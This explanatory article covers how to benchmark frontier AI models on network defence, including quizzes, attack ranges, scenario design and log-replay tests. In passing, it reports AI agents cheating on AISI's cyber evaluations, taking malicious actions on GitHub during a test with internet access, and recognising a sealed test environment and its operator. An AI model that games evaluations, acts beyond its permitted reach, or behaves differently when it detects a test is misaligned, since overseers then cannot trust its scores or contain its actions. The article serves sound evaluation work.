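# Measuring how well frontier AI models defend computer networks: building realistic scenarios and evaluations

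## Defensive security work and the kinds of test used for it

Cyber defence is the work of keeping intruders out of computer networks, detecting those who get in, and limiting and repairing the damage they do. Organisations now give some of this work to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some only answer an analyst's questions, while others run as agents, which repeatedly call tools such as a command line or a database, read the output and choose the next step. The software around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the tools, memory and instructions, and the same model can do much better with one scaffold than with another.

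Researchers measure how good such a system is with benchmarks, which give every model the same tasks and score the results by a set rule. Defence is hard to benchmark. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* that a hacking contest has a single goal, a secret string that the player either captures or does not, whereas someone analysing an incident has to establish who was involved, where it happened and how it unfolded. Data from real incidents is also scarce, because the companies that have it mostly don't share it.

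### An intrusion from start to finish

In an invented example, an attacker targets an accounting firm with 400 employees and tricks a payroll clerk into typing her password into a false sign-in page. At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, the attacker uses that password to get into her laptop through the firm's remote-access service. The laptop holds a saved administrator password, which the attacker uses to connect to the file server. The attacker then packs six gigabytes of clients' tax records into an archive and uploads it to a commercial cloud-storage account. The whole attack takes fifty minutes.

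Security staff would describe this attack using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals (tactics) and the methods they use to reach them (techniques). Signing in with the clerk's password is the technique Valid Accounts, used here for the tactic Initial Access. The move to the file server falls under the tactic Lateral Movement, and the upload falls under the tactic Exfiltration.

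The firm's defenders did much of their work before that Tuesday. They installed updates, fixed flaws in the firm's own software and limited which accounts could reach which machines. They also turned on telemetry, the logs and other records that machines and security products produce about activity on the network, such as sign-ins, programs started and connections opened. They then wrote detection rules, which raise an alert when activity in the telemetry matches a pattern. One rule fires when an account that normally signs in during office hours connects at night from an unfamiliar country.

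That rule fires at ten past two. The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the firm's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. A junior analyst first decides whether the alert is real or a false alarm, a step called triage. If it looks real, the team has to find out which accounts and machines the attacker has touched, what data the attacker has taken and whether the attacker is still inside. The search usually changes direction along the way, since a downloaded file may lead to hidden code and the code to another machine. The team then disables the clerk's account and isolates the laptop and the server by cutting them off from the network. But a firm cannot work without its file server in the week of a tax deadline, so defenders also have to protect availability, which means keeping services running for their legitimate users.

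Afterwards the team removes whatever the attacker left behind, resets passwords, restores the machines and writes a rule that would have caught the upload. It may also go threat hunting, which means searching telemetry for intrusions without an alert or question pointing to one. It might find, for example, an unnoticed intrusion by the same attacker in March.

A test designer can replay all this in an environment, which is the set of machines, data and tools an agent works with during the test. The environment may be a cyber range (an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for practising attack and defence) or just a database of recorded logs. A scenario consists of the attack story, its starting point, the evidence and the defender's task. Because the designer staged the attack, they have the ground truth, a record of what really happened, and can score the answers against it.

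A model's detections can be scored by precision and recall. Suppose the night's telemetry holds two million records and the attacker caused 40 of them. If a model reports 50 records and 30 of them are the attacker's, its precision is 60% (30 of its 50 reports were right) and its recall is 75% (it found 30 of the 40). The base rate, the malicious share of all records, is only 1 in 50,000, so even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. A rule that wrongly flags one harmless record in a thousand would raise about 2,000 false alarms, compared with the 40 malicious records there are to find.

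### Six tasks that a test can set

The incident at the firm involves most of the defensive work that researchers have turned into benchmarks. This work can be divided into six tasks, which differ in what the model is given and what it must produce.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Answering knowledge questions | A question about security, usually with answer options, sometimes with a report or log attached | The right option or options, or a short answer such as the name of a technique |
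| Investigating an alert | An alert or a question, and access to the surrounding telemetry | A verdict (real or false alarm) and an account of what happened, with evidence |
| Threat hunting | Telemetry alone, with no hint of where or whether an attack took place | The malicious records, or the finding that there are none |
| Writing detection rules | A description of an attack method, and telemetry on which to try out queries | A rule that fires on the method and stays quiet on ordinary activity |
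| Responding to an incident | Control over machines that an attacker has entered | A clean network: the attacker out, the damage repaired, the services running |
| Finding and repairing vulnerable code | A program's source code, sometimes with a report of a crash | The place of the flaw, and a patch that closes it without breaking the program |

Investigation and hunting can use the same logs, but an investigation starts from a specific lead. A model that receives the ten-past-two alert has an account, a laptop and a time to start from, while a model that hunts has two million records and nothing to indicate where to start. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests investigation with questions that an agent answers by querying a simulated company's logs.

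Writing a detection rule is a different skill, because the rule has to work on activity that nobody has seen yet. *CTI-REALM* (2026) tests whether a model can turn a published threat report into a working rule. In incident response, which *SecRespond* (2026) covers, and in code repair, the model changes a system that people depend on. Scoring therefore has to count what the model broke as well as what it fixed, which is unnecessary for a quiz or a log search.

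### Choosing the task from the decision

Which of these tasks to test depends on how someone will use the score. For example, the accounting firm might face two decisions that call for very different tests.

If the firm wants to buy an assistant for its analysts, it needs to know how effective and reliable models are at incident analysis, where they fail, and how to choose and update a model as new ones appear, according to Jajodia and colleagues. The firm should test models on alert investigation, using the kinds of log it really has. An analyst will read every answer before acting on it, so a wrong answer takes some minutes to check, and the score should favour findings that come with evidence a person can verify quickly. The firm should also compare analysts who use the assistant with analysts who do not, since a model can often be right without saving anyone time. Jajodia and colleagues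 use the level of a junior analyst as their own standard, reasoning that the senior tiers of a SOC rely heavily on human judgement and leave less to automate.

Now suppose the firm is considering letting an agent isolate machines at night without supervision. If 200 alerts arrive each day and two are real, an agent that misjudges 2% of the false alarms would cut off about four healthy machines a day, twice as many as it could ever isolate correctly. That error rate probably rules out the unsupervised agent, but it matters little for the assistant, where it means four short checks by an analyst. The firm therefore needs an incident-response test with running services, real or simulated users who notice when those services stop, and harmless alerts in a realistic proportion. It should look at the agent's worst runs as well as its average.

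A benchmark made up only of real attacks cannot measure a model's false-positive rate, however hard its scenarios are. The benchmark of Jajodia and colleagues has 25 scenarios for deep investigation, all of them real attacks, and a separate set of 135 alerts that mixes real attacks with false alarms, so only the mixed set could reveal a model that reports everything as an attack.

### Knowledge tests, the first generation

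The earliest benchmarks did not inform either decision very well because they tested models with exam questions. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a critical review by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security vendor SentinelOne, describes the first wave, in 2023, as largely multiple-choice questions about clean text.

CTIBench came a year later and aimed at something more practical. Its subject is cyber threat intelligence, the collection and analysis of information about attackers and their methods. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024), in *CTIBench*, assembled five tasks:

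- 2,500 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o drafted them, mostly from MITRE's web pages, and human checkers corrected wrong answer keys and threw out questions with several right options.
- Root causes: 1,000 descriptions of software vulnerabilities from 2024, for each of which the model names the underlying type of programming weakness, from a catalogue of more than 900.
- Severity: 1,000 vulnerability descriptions from the same source, which the model rates on the industry's standard scale from 0 to 10.
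- Techniques: descriptions of 60 pieces of malware, which the model matches to ATT&CK techniques.
- Attribution: 50 published threat reports with the attacker's name removed, which the model has to supply.

GPT-4 Turbo did best on most of the tasks. It answered 71% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, identified the right weakness for 72% of the vulnerabilities, missed the severity by 1.3 points on average and named the right attacker for 52% of the reports. Those scores are now out of date, but the results still show that a higher multiple-choice score doesn't always mean better performance on practical work. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, beat GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice questions by 61% to 54%, but GPT-3.5 did better on all four of the other tasks. On technique extraction, GPT-3.5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are, was 0.31, compared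 with 0.16 for Llama 3 8B.

*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) reports that a successor called AthenaBench draws its questions continuously from live sources and adds a task on recommending countermeasures. Fresh questions help when models have seen the old ones in training. They help less with the other problem with knowledge tests, which is that models already score close to the maximum. *CyberCertBench* (2026) lists scores of 95.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 97.5% for GPT-5 on CyberMetric, a quiz on security standards and general security knowledge. The listed scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a set of 80 questions. If so, GPT-5 answered only two more questions correctly than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was released more than two years earlier.

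*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, aims to keep the convenience of an exam while using much harder material. It covers two jobs that take analysts a lot of time. For malware analysis, the researchers ran real malicious Windows programs in a sandbox, a sealed machine that records everything a program does. The model answers 609 questions, each about one of the resulting logs. The samples include ransomware, password stealers and tools that switch off security products. For threat-intelligence reasoning, the model answers 588 questions, each about one of 45 published reports, which it receives as page images. Some of these questions need several steps, such as linking a piece of malware to the flaw it exploits and the flaw to the industry at risk. Llama models drafted most of the questions, and security experts checked and edited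 every one.

A malware question has up to ten options and a threat-intelligence question up to six. Several options may be right, and the model earns credit only if it picks all the right ones and no others. Six options allow 63 different non-empty selections, so a random pick succeeds about 1.6% of the time, close to the 1.7% baseline that Deason and colleagues give for the threat-intelligence part. Their baseline for the malware part is 0.63%.

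Against those baselines, models scored 23–34% on malware analysis and 43–53% on threat intelligence. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because partly correct answers get no credit. If the right options are A, C and D, a model that answers A and C scores zero, though an analyst might find that answer useful. The paper therefore also reports a Jaccard score, which is the number of options in both the model's answer and the key divided by the number in either. In this example it is two thirds.

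Several details of the study matter to anyone who wants to build a similar test:

- When the paper first came out, Cybersecurity News reported malware scores of roughly 15–28%. A Microsoft group then found a bug in the benchmark's code, and the correction of October 2025 lifted the range to 23–34%. The ends of the range moved by six to eight points, while the whole distance between the best and the worst model is eleven.
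- The sandbox logs often filled or exceeded a model's working memory of 128,000 tokens (fragments of words), yet shortening them hardly changed the scores. Perhaps the filter simply kept the right parts. It may also mean that picking the few telling lines out of a mass of dull ones, a large part of an analyst's day, counts for little in the result.
- Models that reason at length before they answer did not show the jump that they show in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suspect a lack of security material in the training, which is plausible but which they did not test.
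- Llama models wrote the questions and also sat the exam, and the paper concedes that this could flatter them.

The results cover models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro; GPT-5 and Claude 4 appeared too late for the study. Both parts are in Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, a public version of Meta's wider test suite, so readers can run them on newer models. Deason and colleagues say that a score does not predict accuracy in any particular organisation, and offer it as a relative signal of which of two systems reasons better. The accounting firm could use the scores to help draw up a shortlist of assistants, but not to justify letting an agent isolate machines.

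### Whether knowledge carries over to live tasks

If models that know more also did better in practice, a quiz could replace a more expensive live exercise. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested some of the same models on both. They work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, and two of the models, alias0 and alias1, are the company's own. The live exercises included Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that each yield a secret string when solved, and a group of small cyber ranges.

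| Model | CyberMetric (quiz) | Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 88% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 10% | no result |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 28% | 60% |

The gap between 89% and 31% is weak evidence by itself, because one test may just be harder than the other. Comparing the models within each test is more informative. Four models score within two points of each other on the quiz, but the best of them solves three times as many puzzles as the worst. GPT-5 ranks last of the four on the quiz and first on the cyber ranges. The set has about 35 puzzles, so each is worth nearly three points. The difference between 31% and 28% is therefore a single puzzle, which is too small to be meaningful, while the difference between 28% and 10% is about six puzzles.

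Most of these live tasks test attack, so they provide less evidence about defence than they appear to. In Cybench, models score points by breaking in, and in the cyber ranges every model ran as a "red team" agent, which plays the attacker. Only the attack-and-defence matches test defence. In each match, two teams receive identical flawed services for 20 minutes, and each team has one agent that attacks the opponent and one that patches its own side. Teams earn points for capturing the other side's secrets and for every round in which their own service stays up. Across ten machines, GPT-5 beat alias1 on four, lost on two and tied on four.

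Sanz-Gómez and colleagues present such results as success rates of 20–40%, but these are shares of wins against another model, so two flawless defenders would tie every match and score zero. Their record of the matches is more informative about defence. Services often broke or went down altogether, which is the failure of availability that the accounting firm would fear from an agent allowed to act without restriction. The company ranked its own products here, but the table shows no obvious bias against its rivals, as GPT-5 led both on the ranges and in the matches.

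*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) comes closer to defenders' daily work. It follows a real threat-research workflow in three stages: sorting incoming articles by relevance, researching the relevant ones further, and drafting a report on who was behind an incident and what caused it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the material consists of 488 articles and 55 web addresses. It interprets the result as refuting the assumption that good scores on structured threat-intelligence tests predict good open-ended analysis. The survey also notes that the workflow comes from one organisation, that the experts' criteria are only partly public, and that the study tested models without an agent's tools. The evidence for the refutation is therefore narrow, though it is consistent with the hacking results and the earlier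 reversal between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5.

SentinelLABS offers an explanation that fits all three. In a multiple-choice test, somebody has already asked the right question and gathered the right evidence, which is the hardest part of the job in a SOC. (SentinelOne sells security products and has a stake in how buyers judge AI models, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it.) In a quiz about the accounting firm, the model would be given the sign-in at two in the morning and would only have to name the technique it matches. An analyst would have to notice that sign-in among two million records, suspect that someone other than the clerk was using the account, and think of checking the file server.

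## Designing a scenario that resembles a real network under attack

A good scenario requires the model to notice that something is wrong and work out where to look, which a quiz would do for it. Building one takes eight steps. The designer states the claim that the test should settle, chooses a network and its users, generates their normal activity, picks an attack, places sensors, decides what the defender may see and do, records the ground truth, and finally has human experts try the scenario and corrects it. The order matters because designers who start with an interesting attack tend to build a network that contains little else.

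In this example, the accounting firm from earlier is considering letting an agent isolate machines at night without supervision. The firm's figures, including prices, are all hypothetical.

### The claim and the network

A claim is useful if some result would contradict it, and "The agent is good at incident response" is too vague for that. The firm instead writes that when an attacker signs in at night with a stolen password, the agent will cut the attacker off before any client data leaves the network, and that it will isolate at most one healthy machine per 100 harmless alerts. To test this claim, the scenario needs running machines that the agent can act on, an attack that progresses while the agent responds, and alerts that are mostly harmless. For an assistant that only reads logs, a test using recorded logs would be enough and would cost far less.

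Designers usually build the network in one of four ways:

- A simulation is a program that keeps track of an imaginary network and calculates the effect of each action. Runs cost almost nothing and repeat exactly, but only the events that the programmer thought of can happen. A defender who tries an unusual but sensible command gets an error.
- Virtual machines run real operating systems on shared hardware. They produce real logs, and the designer can restore a saved copy of the whole network after each run. They cost more than a simulation, their timing varies a little between runs, and some security features do not work properly on them.
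- A cloud tenant is a separate customer account with a commercial cloud provider. It has the same sign-in service and consoles that many companies use. But the provider bills for use, restricts which attacks customers may stage, and changes its products without notice, so the same attack can leave different logs six months later.
- Physical equipment matters when the attack could damage machinery. A US energy laboratory combines power-grid hardware with emulated and simulated systems in a range that NLR's *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* describes. Hardware is usually the most expensive option and the slowest to reset.

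Some testers use a real network instead of building one. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes having models search its own cloud environment for configuration mistakes. Such a network is realistic, but nobody has a complete list of its mistakes, nobody would stage a destructive attack on it, and the same test can't be repeated once engineers fix what the models found.

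The firm chooses virtual machines because the agent has to act on them and every model should be tested on the same night's events. It builds a copy of its network at one sixteenth of the real size, with 25 laptops for 25 simulated employees and five servers for files, sign-ins, email, remote access and log collection. The 30 machines cost ten cents an hour each, or $36 in total for a twelve-hour night.

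### Normal activity and the attack

The simulated employees can follow scripts that open files and send email on a timetable. Scripts are cheap to run and repeat exactly, but they are so regular that any irregular activity stands out. Language models can play the employees with more variety, but they cost more and never repeat exactly. Recordings of real staff are the most realistic, but they raise privacy problems and can't react to the defender, so a recorded employee keeps opening files on a server that the defender has already cut off.

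The firm uses scripts that include a harmless counterpart to everything the attacker will do. The attacker will sign in at night from an unfamiliar country, so the scripts have a travelling partner sign in at odd hours. The attacker will use an administrator's account, so an IT contractor does maintenance at one in the morning. The attacker will upload six gigabytes to a cloud service, so the payroll office sends a backup of about that size every Friday. The scripts run for 14 days before the test starts and, at roughly 1,000 records per machine per hour, leave about 10 million records of history.

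Alerts should be scaled down too. The real firm receives 200 a day, two of them real, so its one-sixteenth copy should receive about 12 a day, or six a night. To keep the share of real alerts near 1%, the copy needs about 16 quiet nights for every night with an attack. The agent starts each night with its memory cleared and is not told whether the night includes an attack.

The attack should come from a documented intrusion, because designers who invent one tend to pick steps they already know how to detect. Published incident reports supply the order of the steps and the attacker's pace and mistakes. A model may have read the same reports in training, so the designer keeps the structure and changes the particulars. The security company Irregular structures attacks with attack trees, which record what each step requires and what constrains it. For example, uploading a company's files might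 require access to the file server, which requires an administrator's password, which requires a laptop on which somebody has saved one. The designer can change one branch to make a new version of the scenario without designing it from scratch. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* measures attacking skill, but the reason for its design also applies to defence: models that do well on single tasks often fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors.

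Staging the steps of an attack takes skill, but it is getting cheaper. According to AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory use Anthropic's Claude to automate the reproduction of complex attacks, which reduces time and cost.

In the firm's main version, the attacker signs in at 2:00, the alert arrives at 2:10, and the upload runs from 2:35 to 2:50. Four other versions use different employees, hours and cloud services, and in one of them the attacker finds no saved password and steals only the contents of the laptop. A script carries out the attack in all five versions, so every model faces the same attacker. If the defender disables the first stolen account, the script switches to a second. An attacker that chooses its own actions would be more realistic but much harder to repeat,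 and it calls for a different kind of test.

### Sensors, permissions and the answer key

Complete logging on every machine is convenient for the designer but unrealistic. FedTech (2026) describes a breach at Idaho National Laboratory, a US research centre, through a system that still had its default credentials. Users there had complained that security tools slowed their computers, and somebody had effectively disabled some of the tools. These tools could still report a problem but weren't allowed to react to it. The accounting firm's network is built with similar gaps. Three of the 25 laptops send no records. The file server logs who signs in but not which files they open. The remote-access service delivers its records ten minutes late, so a sign-in at two o'clock raises an alert at ten past.

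Next, the designer decides what the defender may see and do. An agent that can only recommend actions is safe to test, but the test doesn't show what it would do with real powers. If the agent has an administrator's full powers, it might earn a perfect score by shutting down all of the company's systems. The firm's agent can search the logs, look up who owns each machine, disable accounts and isolate machines, but it can't shut off remote access for everyone. It can also message the IT manager, who replies after 15 minutes. The upload starts 25 minutes after the alert, so asking permission uses up more than half the time the agent has to prevent any loss.

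Designers need to decide separately whether to give the agent internet access. Real analysts look things up online all the time, but an agent with a connection can also reach people outside the test. AISI used to routinely allow internet access in its cyber tests. In one of those tests, agents took malicious actions on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and AISI had to work with the company to remove what an agent had left there. The firm disconnects its range from the internet and gives the agent a saved copy of some reference pages.

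The firm records the ground truth by having its attack script log the time, machine and account for every action, then matching those entries to the telemetry. In the main version, the script takes 12 actions. Nine leave a total of 40 records, and the other three leave none because they fall in the sensor gaps. The answer key has to mark those three as invisible, or the scorer will penalise a defender for not reporting actions that don't appear in the telemetry. The key also gives the innocent explanation for each harmless alert and notes, minute by minute, whether the simulated employees could reach their files. Designers who start from a real incident have no script, so experts have to label the records by hand, which is slow and probably leaves some of the attacker's activity unlabelled.

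### Trying it on people first

The firm hires three analysts who have not seen the design and gives each of them one attack night and two quiet ones. The first isolates the right laptop in four minutes by searching for sign-ins after midnight. The attacker's was the only one, because the travelling partner's script had crashed on the third day. The second notices a machine called "kali", the default name on Kali Linux, a common collection of attack tools. The third blocks one account, and the attack script switches to a second. He disables that one too, but the key lists it as innocent.

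The firm then repairs the script, renames the machine, corrects the key and brings in three new analysts. Two of them contain the attack in about 20 minutes and one acts too late, which suggests that the scenario is solvable but not trivial. The six analysts work a total of 18 nights at $800 a night, which costs $14,400. That is about 19 times the $756 in machine time needed to run one model through 16 quiet nights and five attack nights, excluding the cost of the model itself. But without the analysts, the firm would have been measuring how quickly a model finds a crashed script.

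The firm should also check that the scenario is large enough to support its claim. The 21 nights contain five real alerts and 121 harmless ones. (Real alerts now make up 4% of the total, which the scorer can correct for by weighting.) Suppose an agent wrongly isolates a machine on 2% of harmless alerts, twice the rate that the claim allows. It would still have about a 9% chance of handling all 121 without a mistake. More nights with new harmless alerts would reduce that chance. Replaying the same nights would help less, since an agent that judges an alert correctly once will probably do so again.

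### Eight parts of realism

A designer can check each part of a scenario's realism separately, since "realistic" is too vague to check as a whole. When one part is unrealistic, the model often gets a shortcut to a good score. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a designer should assume that models will use any shortcut available.

| Part | Check | Shortcut if the check fails |
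|---|---|---|
| Network | Compare machine names, software and stored files with a real company's; list everything that is reachable from the starting point | Look only at the machines that have any content, or at those with odd names |
| Normal activity | Count the harmless examples of each kind of action the attacker takes | Flag whatever happened only once |
| Attacker behaviour | Trace each step and each pause to a published intrusion | Search for famous attack tools, or for actions at machine speed |
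| Telemetry | Compare volume, delays, missing fields and silent machines with a real export | Pick the records whose dates or format differ from the rest |
| Base rate | Count the real attacks per 100 alerts, and include periods with none | Report an attack every time |
| Time pressure | Keep the attack running while the agent thinks | Read every log before doing anything |
| Authority to act | Compare the agent's permissions with a real SOC's written rules | Use a power that no analyst has |
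| Cost of a wrong action | Run a dummy defender that isolates everything, and see whether its score collapses | Shut down the network |

Simple programs can do several of these checks. To look for telltale records, the designer can use a short script that ranks records by how rare their value is in a single column of the telemetry, such as the date, machine name or record length. If the malicious records rank near the top, a model could find them without understanding the attack. This often happens when a designer inserts an attack recorded in August into background traffic from June. Shifting the dates may not be enough, because a file name or software version can still reveal the month.

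Some details of a scenario can reveal that it is a test. AISI ran an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A defender that recognizes a test has reason to expect an attack, which defeats the purpose of giving the scenario a realistic base rate of attacks.

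Tests of agents that look for weaknesses on a client's behalf offer a precedent for measuring the harm a wrong action can do. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a pilot study at Stanford, Ho tested four models in two small scenarios, a web application and a simulated water-treatment plant, to measure whether they made progress while keeping the systems available.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

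AISI's ranges are a good test of the list because they are elaborate and AISI is frank about their limits. The Last Ones, built with the security company SpecterOps, represents a corporate network of roughly 20 machines in four segments, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. An agent plays the attacker and must complete 32 steps, ending with stealing data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones so an agent that gets halfway still earns credit.

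AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model later became the first to finish the range, in three of ten attempts.

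Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over those ten attempts. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18. Designers should therefore publish the individual runs as well as the average, to show how reliable a model is. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, while the earlier press report gives GPT-5.5 two. With ten attempts per model, a single run changes the success rate by ten percentage points, so small differences between models on this range mean little.

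Cooling Tower is a second range, with a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery. The most recent models in the technical paper completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish, but AISI warned that this didn't show it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The later version finished in three of ten attempts. A defensive scenario could have the same problem. If a model has to search logs to find the server it must repair, a low score on repair might only mean that it never found the server.

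Of the features on the list, The Last Ones has a network of several connected machines and a long attack, but it lacks most of what a defender would deal with. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alerts. The agent is limited by a token budget, and nobody interrupts it if it is slow. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks that it already has access to.

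### Fourteen or twenty hours

AISI's technical paper estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for The Last Ones, while its Mythos Preview post estimates 20 without explaining the difference. AISI may have revised its view after watching more runs, or counted the work differently. Later works such as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls and cyber security, repeat the higher figure, but it still comes from AISI, so the repetition adds no support. Until somebody times experts on the whole range, the estimate is best cited as "14 to 20 hours".

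In the paper's best run, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI equated with about 6 of the 14 hours in the lower estimate. At that rate, a person would take about 16 minutes on average for each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten. The model therefore completed 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work, measured in human time.

The uncertainty does not affect AISI's published trend in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, because AISI calculates the trend from a set of shorter tasks, not from its ranges. It timed human experts on over a third of those tasks. For a defensive scenario, the trial with analysts is the natural time to collect such measurements. The 20-minute figure for the accounting firm came from such a trial, though with only two people.

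### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported on a harder range called Zero Energy, which represents the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The company's office, management and research systems are separate. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each machine runs endpoint protection, which is software that automatically blocks malicious activity. AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. The agents began without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

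OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429; an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though AISI said it might with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. The range therefore clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, which differ from each other only in time and cost.

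The institute had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It now expects that models could become able to solve new ranges before their builders finish them. This favors building scenarios from parts that a designer can vary easily, as the accounting firm did with its five attack nights.

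A misconfigured router also made the range easier by letting the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no credentials, but AISI says that they started from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who is already inside. The result is therefore little evidence of whether they could break in from outside. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that the next version will strengthen the isolation and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Reviewing an architecture does not reveal how a router was later configured, but the first check in the table might have caught the error, because a scan from the starting machine would have listed systems that should have been out of reach.

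AISI gave several other caveats. It had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. No SOC watched the network, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also turned off some Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they did not work well on its virtual machines. All of this made the attack easier. The network was also small, with no cloud sign-in service, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. This probably made the attack harder, since old systems often give an attacker a way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, but warns that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

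### Why an attacker's range does not measure defence

If a defending agent were placed in Zero Energy as it stands, nearly everything unusual would be the attacker's doing, because the network has no real users. The agent could flag all of it and seldom be wrong. It could also isolate all the machines in the first minute, which would stop the attacker and disrupt no employee's work. The defence would then get a perfect score if it were scored on the attacker's success.

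The record from an attack range also isn't enough to score a defender, because it lists only the steps that the attacker completed. A defender's score depends on which log records those steps produced, which similar records were harmless, and which services had to stay up. A designer can't always add this information afterwards, because the evidence doesn't exist if nobody placed sensors before the run.

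Recordings from such ranges may also make a defender look better than it is. The agents in The Last Ones had no reason to avoid detection. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the NCSC observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which describes another set of ranges for testing attackers, likewise found that models left warning signals when they faced defences. A defender that catches these attackers might still miss a patient human attacker.

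An attack range measures one part of defence, which is how well a fixed set of protections holds against a given model. Zero Energy's protections stopped GPT-5.6 Sol under the conditions of the test, but did not stop GPT-6 Astra. This result is useful to whoever designs the network, but it doesn't show whether a model can watch over that network, because no model was trying to do so.

To measure a defender, a tester has to run the same attack with and without it and compare the outcomes. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) did this with live opponents. Attacking agents succeeded 41–100% of the time on ranges without a defender, but in one military scenario, a defending agent kept them out of all 15 machines. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders when testing attackers as well, and AISI announced in spring 2026 that it would build ranges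 with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines but nobody to monitor the network or respond. Testing defence on it would require simulated employees whose work is interrupted by the defender's mistakes, telemetry with realistic gaps, and days without an attack.

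## Building investigations from recorded attack logs

A designer can test an assistant that only reads logs by staging an attack once, saving the logs and letting every model search the same copy. This method, called log replay, is exactly repeatable, but it can't test an agent that isolates machines, because the agent's actions can't change the recorded logs.

Two benchmarks that use log replay have produced very different results. In Microsoft's *ExCyTIn-Bench*, models answer questions that each have one short answer, and the best model has earned about 61% of the available credit. The Cyber Defense Benchmark, from the security company Simbian, requires models to find every malicious record without a lead, and the best model found less than 5% of them. Models may well be worse at hunting than at answering questions, but the tests also differ in what they count and in where their answer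 keys come from.

### From a recording to a searchable database

Building a test from recorded logs takes seven steps:

1. Obtain the attack telemetry. A designer can stage the attack or use a public recording. Splunk's *Attack Data* is a library of recordings sorted by ATT&CK technique, and Simbian used another public collection, OTRF Security-Datasets. One technique isn't an intrusion, so the designer usually has to string several recordings together.
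2. Mix in normal activity. It should come from the same kinds of machine and the same logging products as the attack. The ExCyTIn-Bench researchers ensured this by using a whole company's logs from the time of the attacks.
3. Shift the times. The designer moves each attack to a chosen point in the normal activity and keeps the gaps between its records. Any dates inside file names and commands have to move by the same amount.
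4. Rename machines and users. Each name needs a single substitute that replaces it everywhere. If the payroll clerk's laptop had a new name in the sign-in log and its old one in the log of programs, no query could connect the two.
5. Load the records into a database, and decide whether to include the alerts that security products raised at the time.
6. Let the agent send queries, and set a limit. ExCyTIn-Bench allows 25 turns in its main test and shortens very long results to 15 rows.
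7. Derive the answer key, then run a few queries with known results to check that the shifting and renaming broke nothing.

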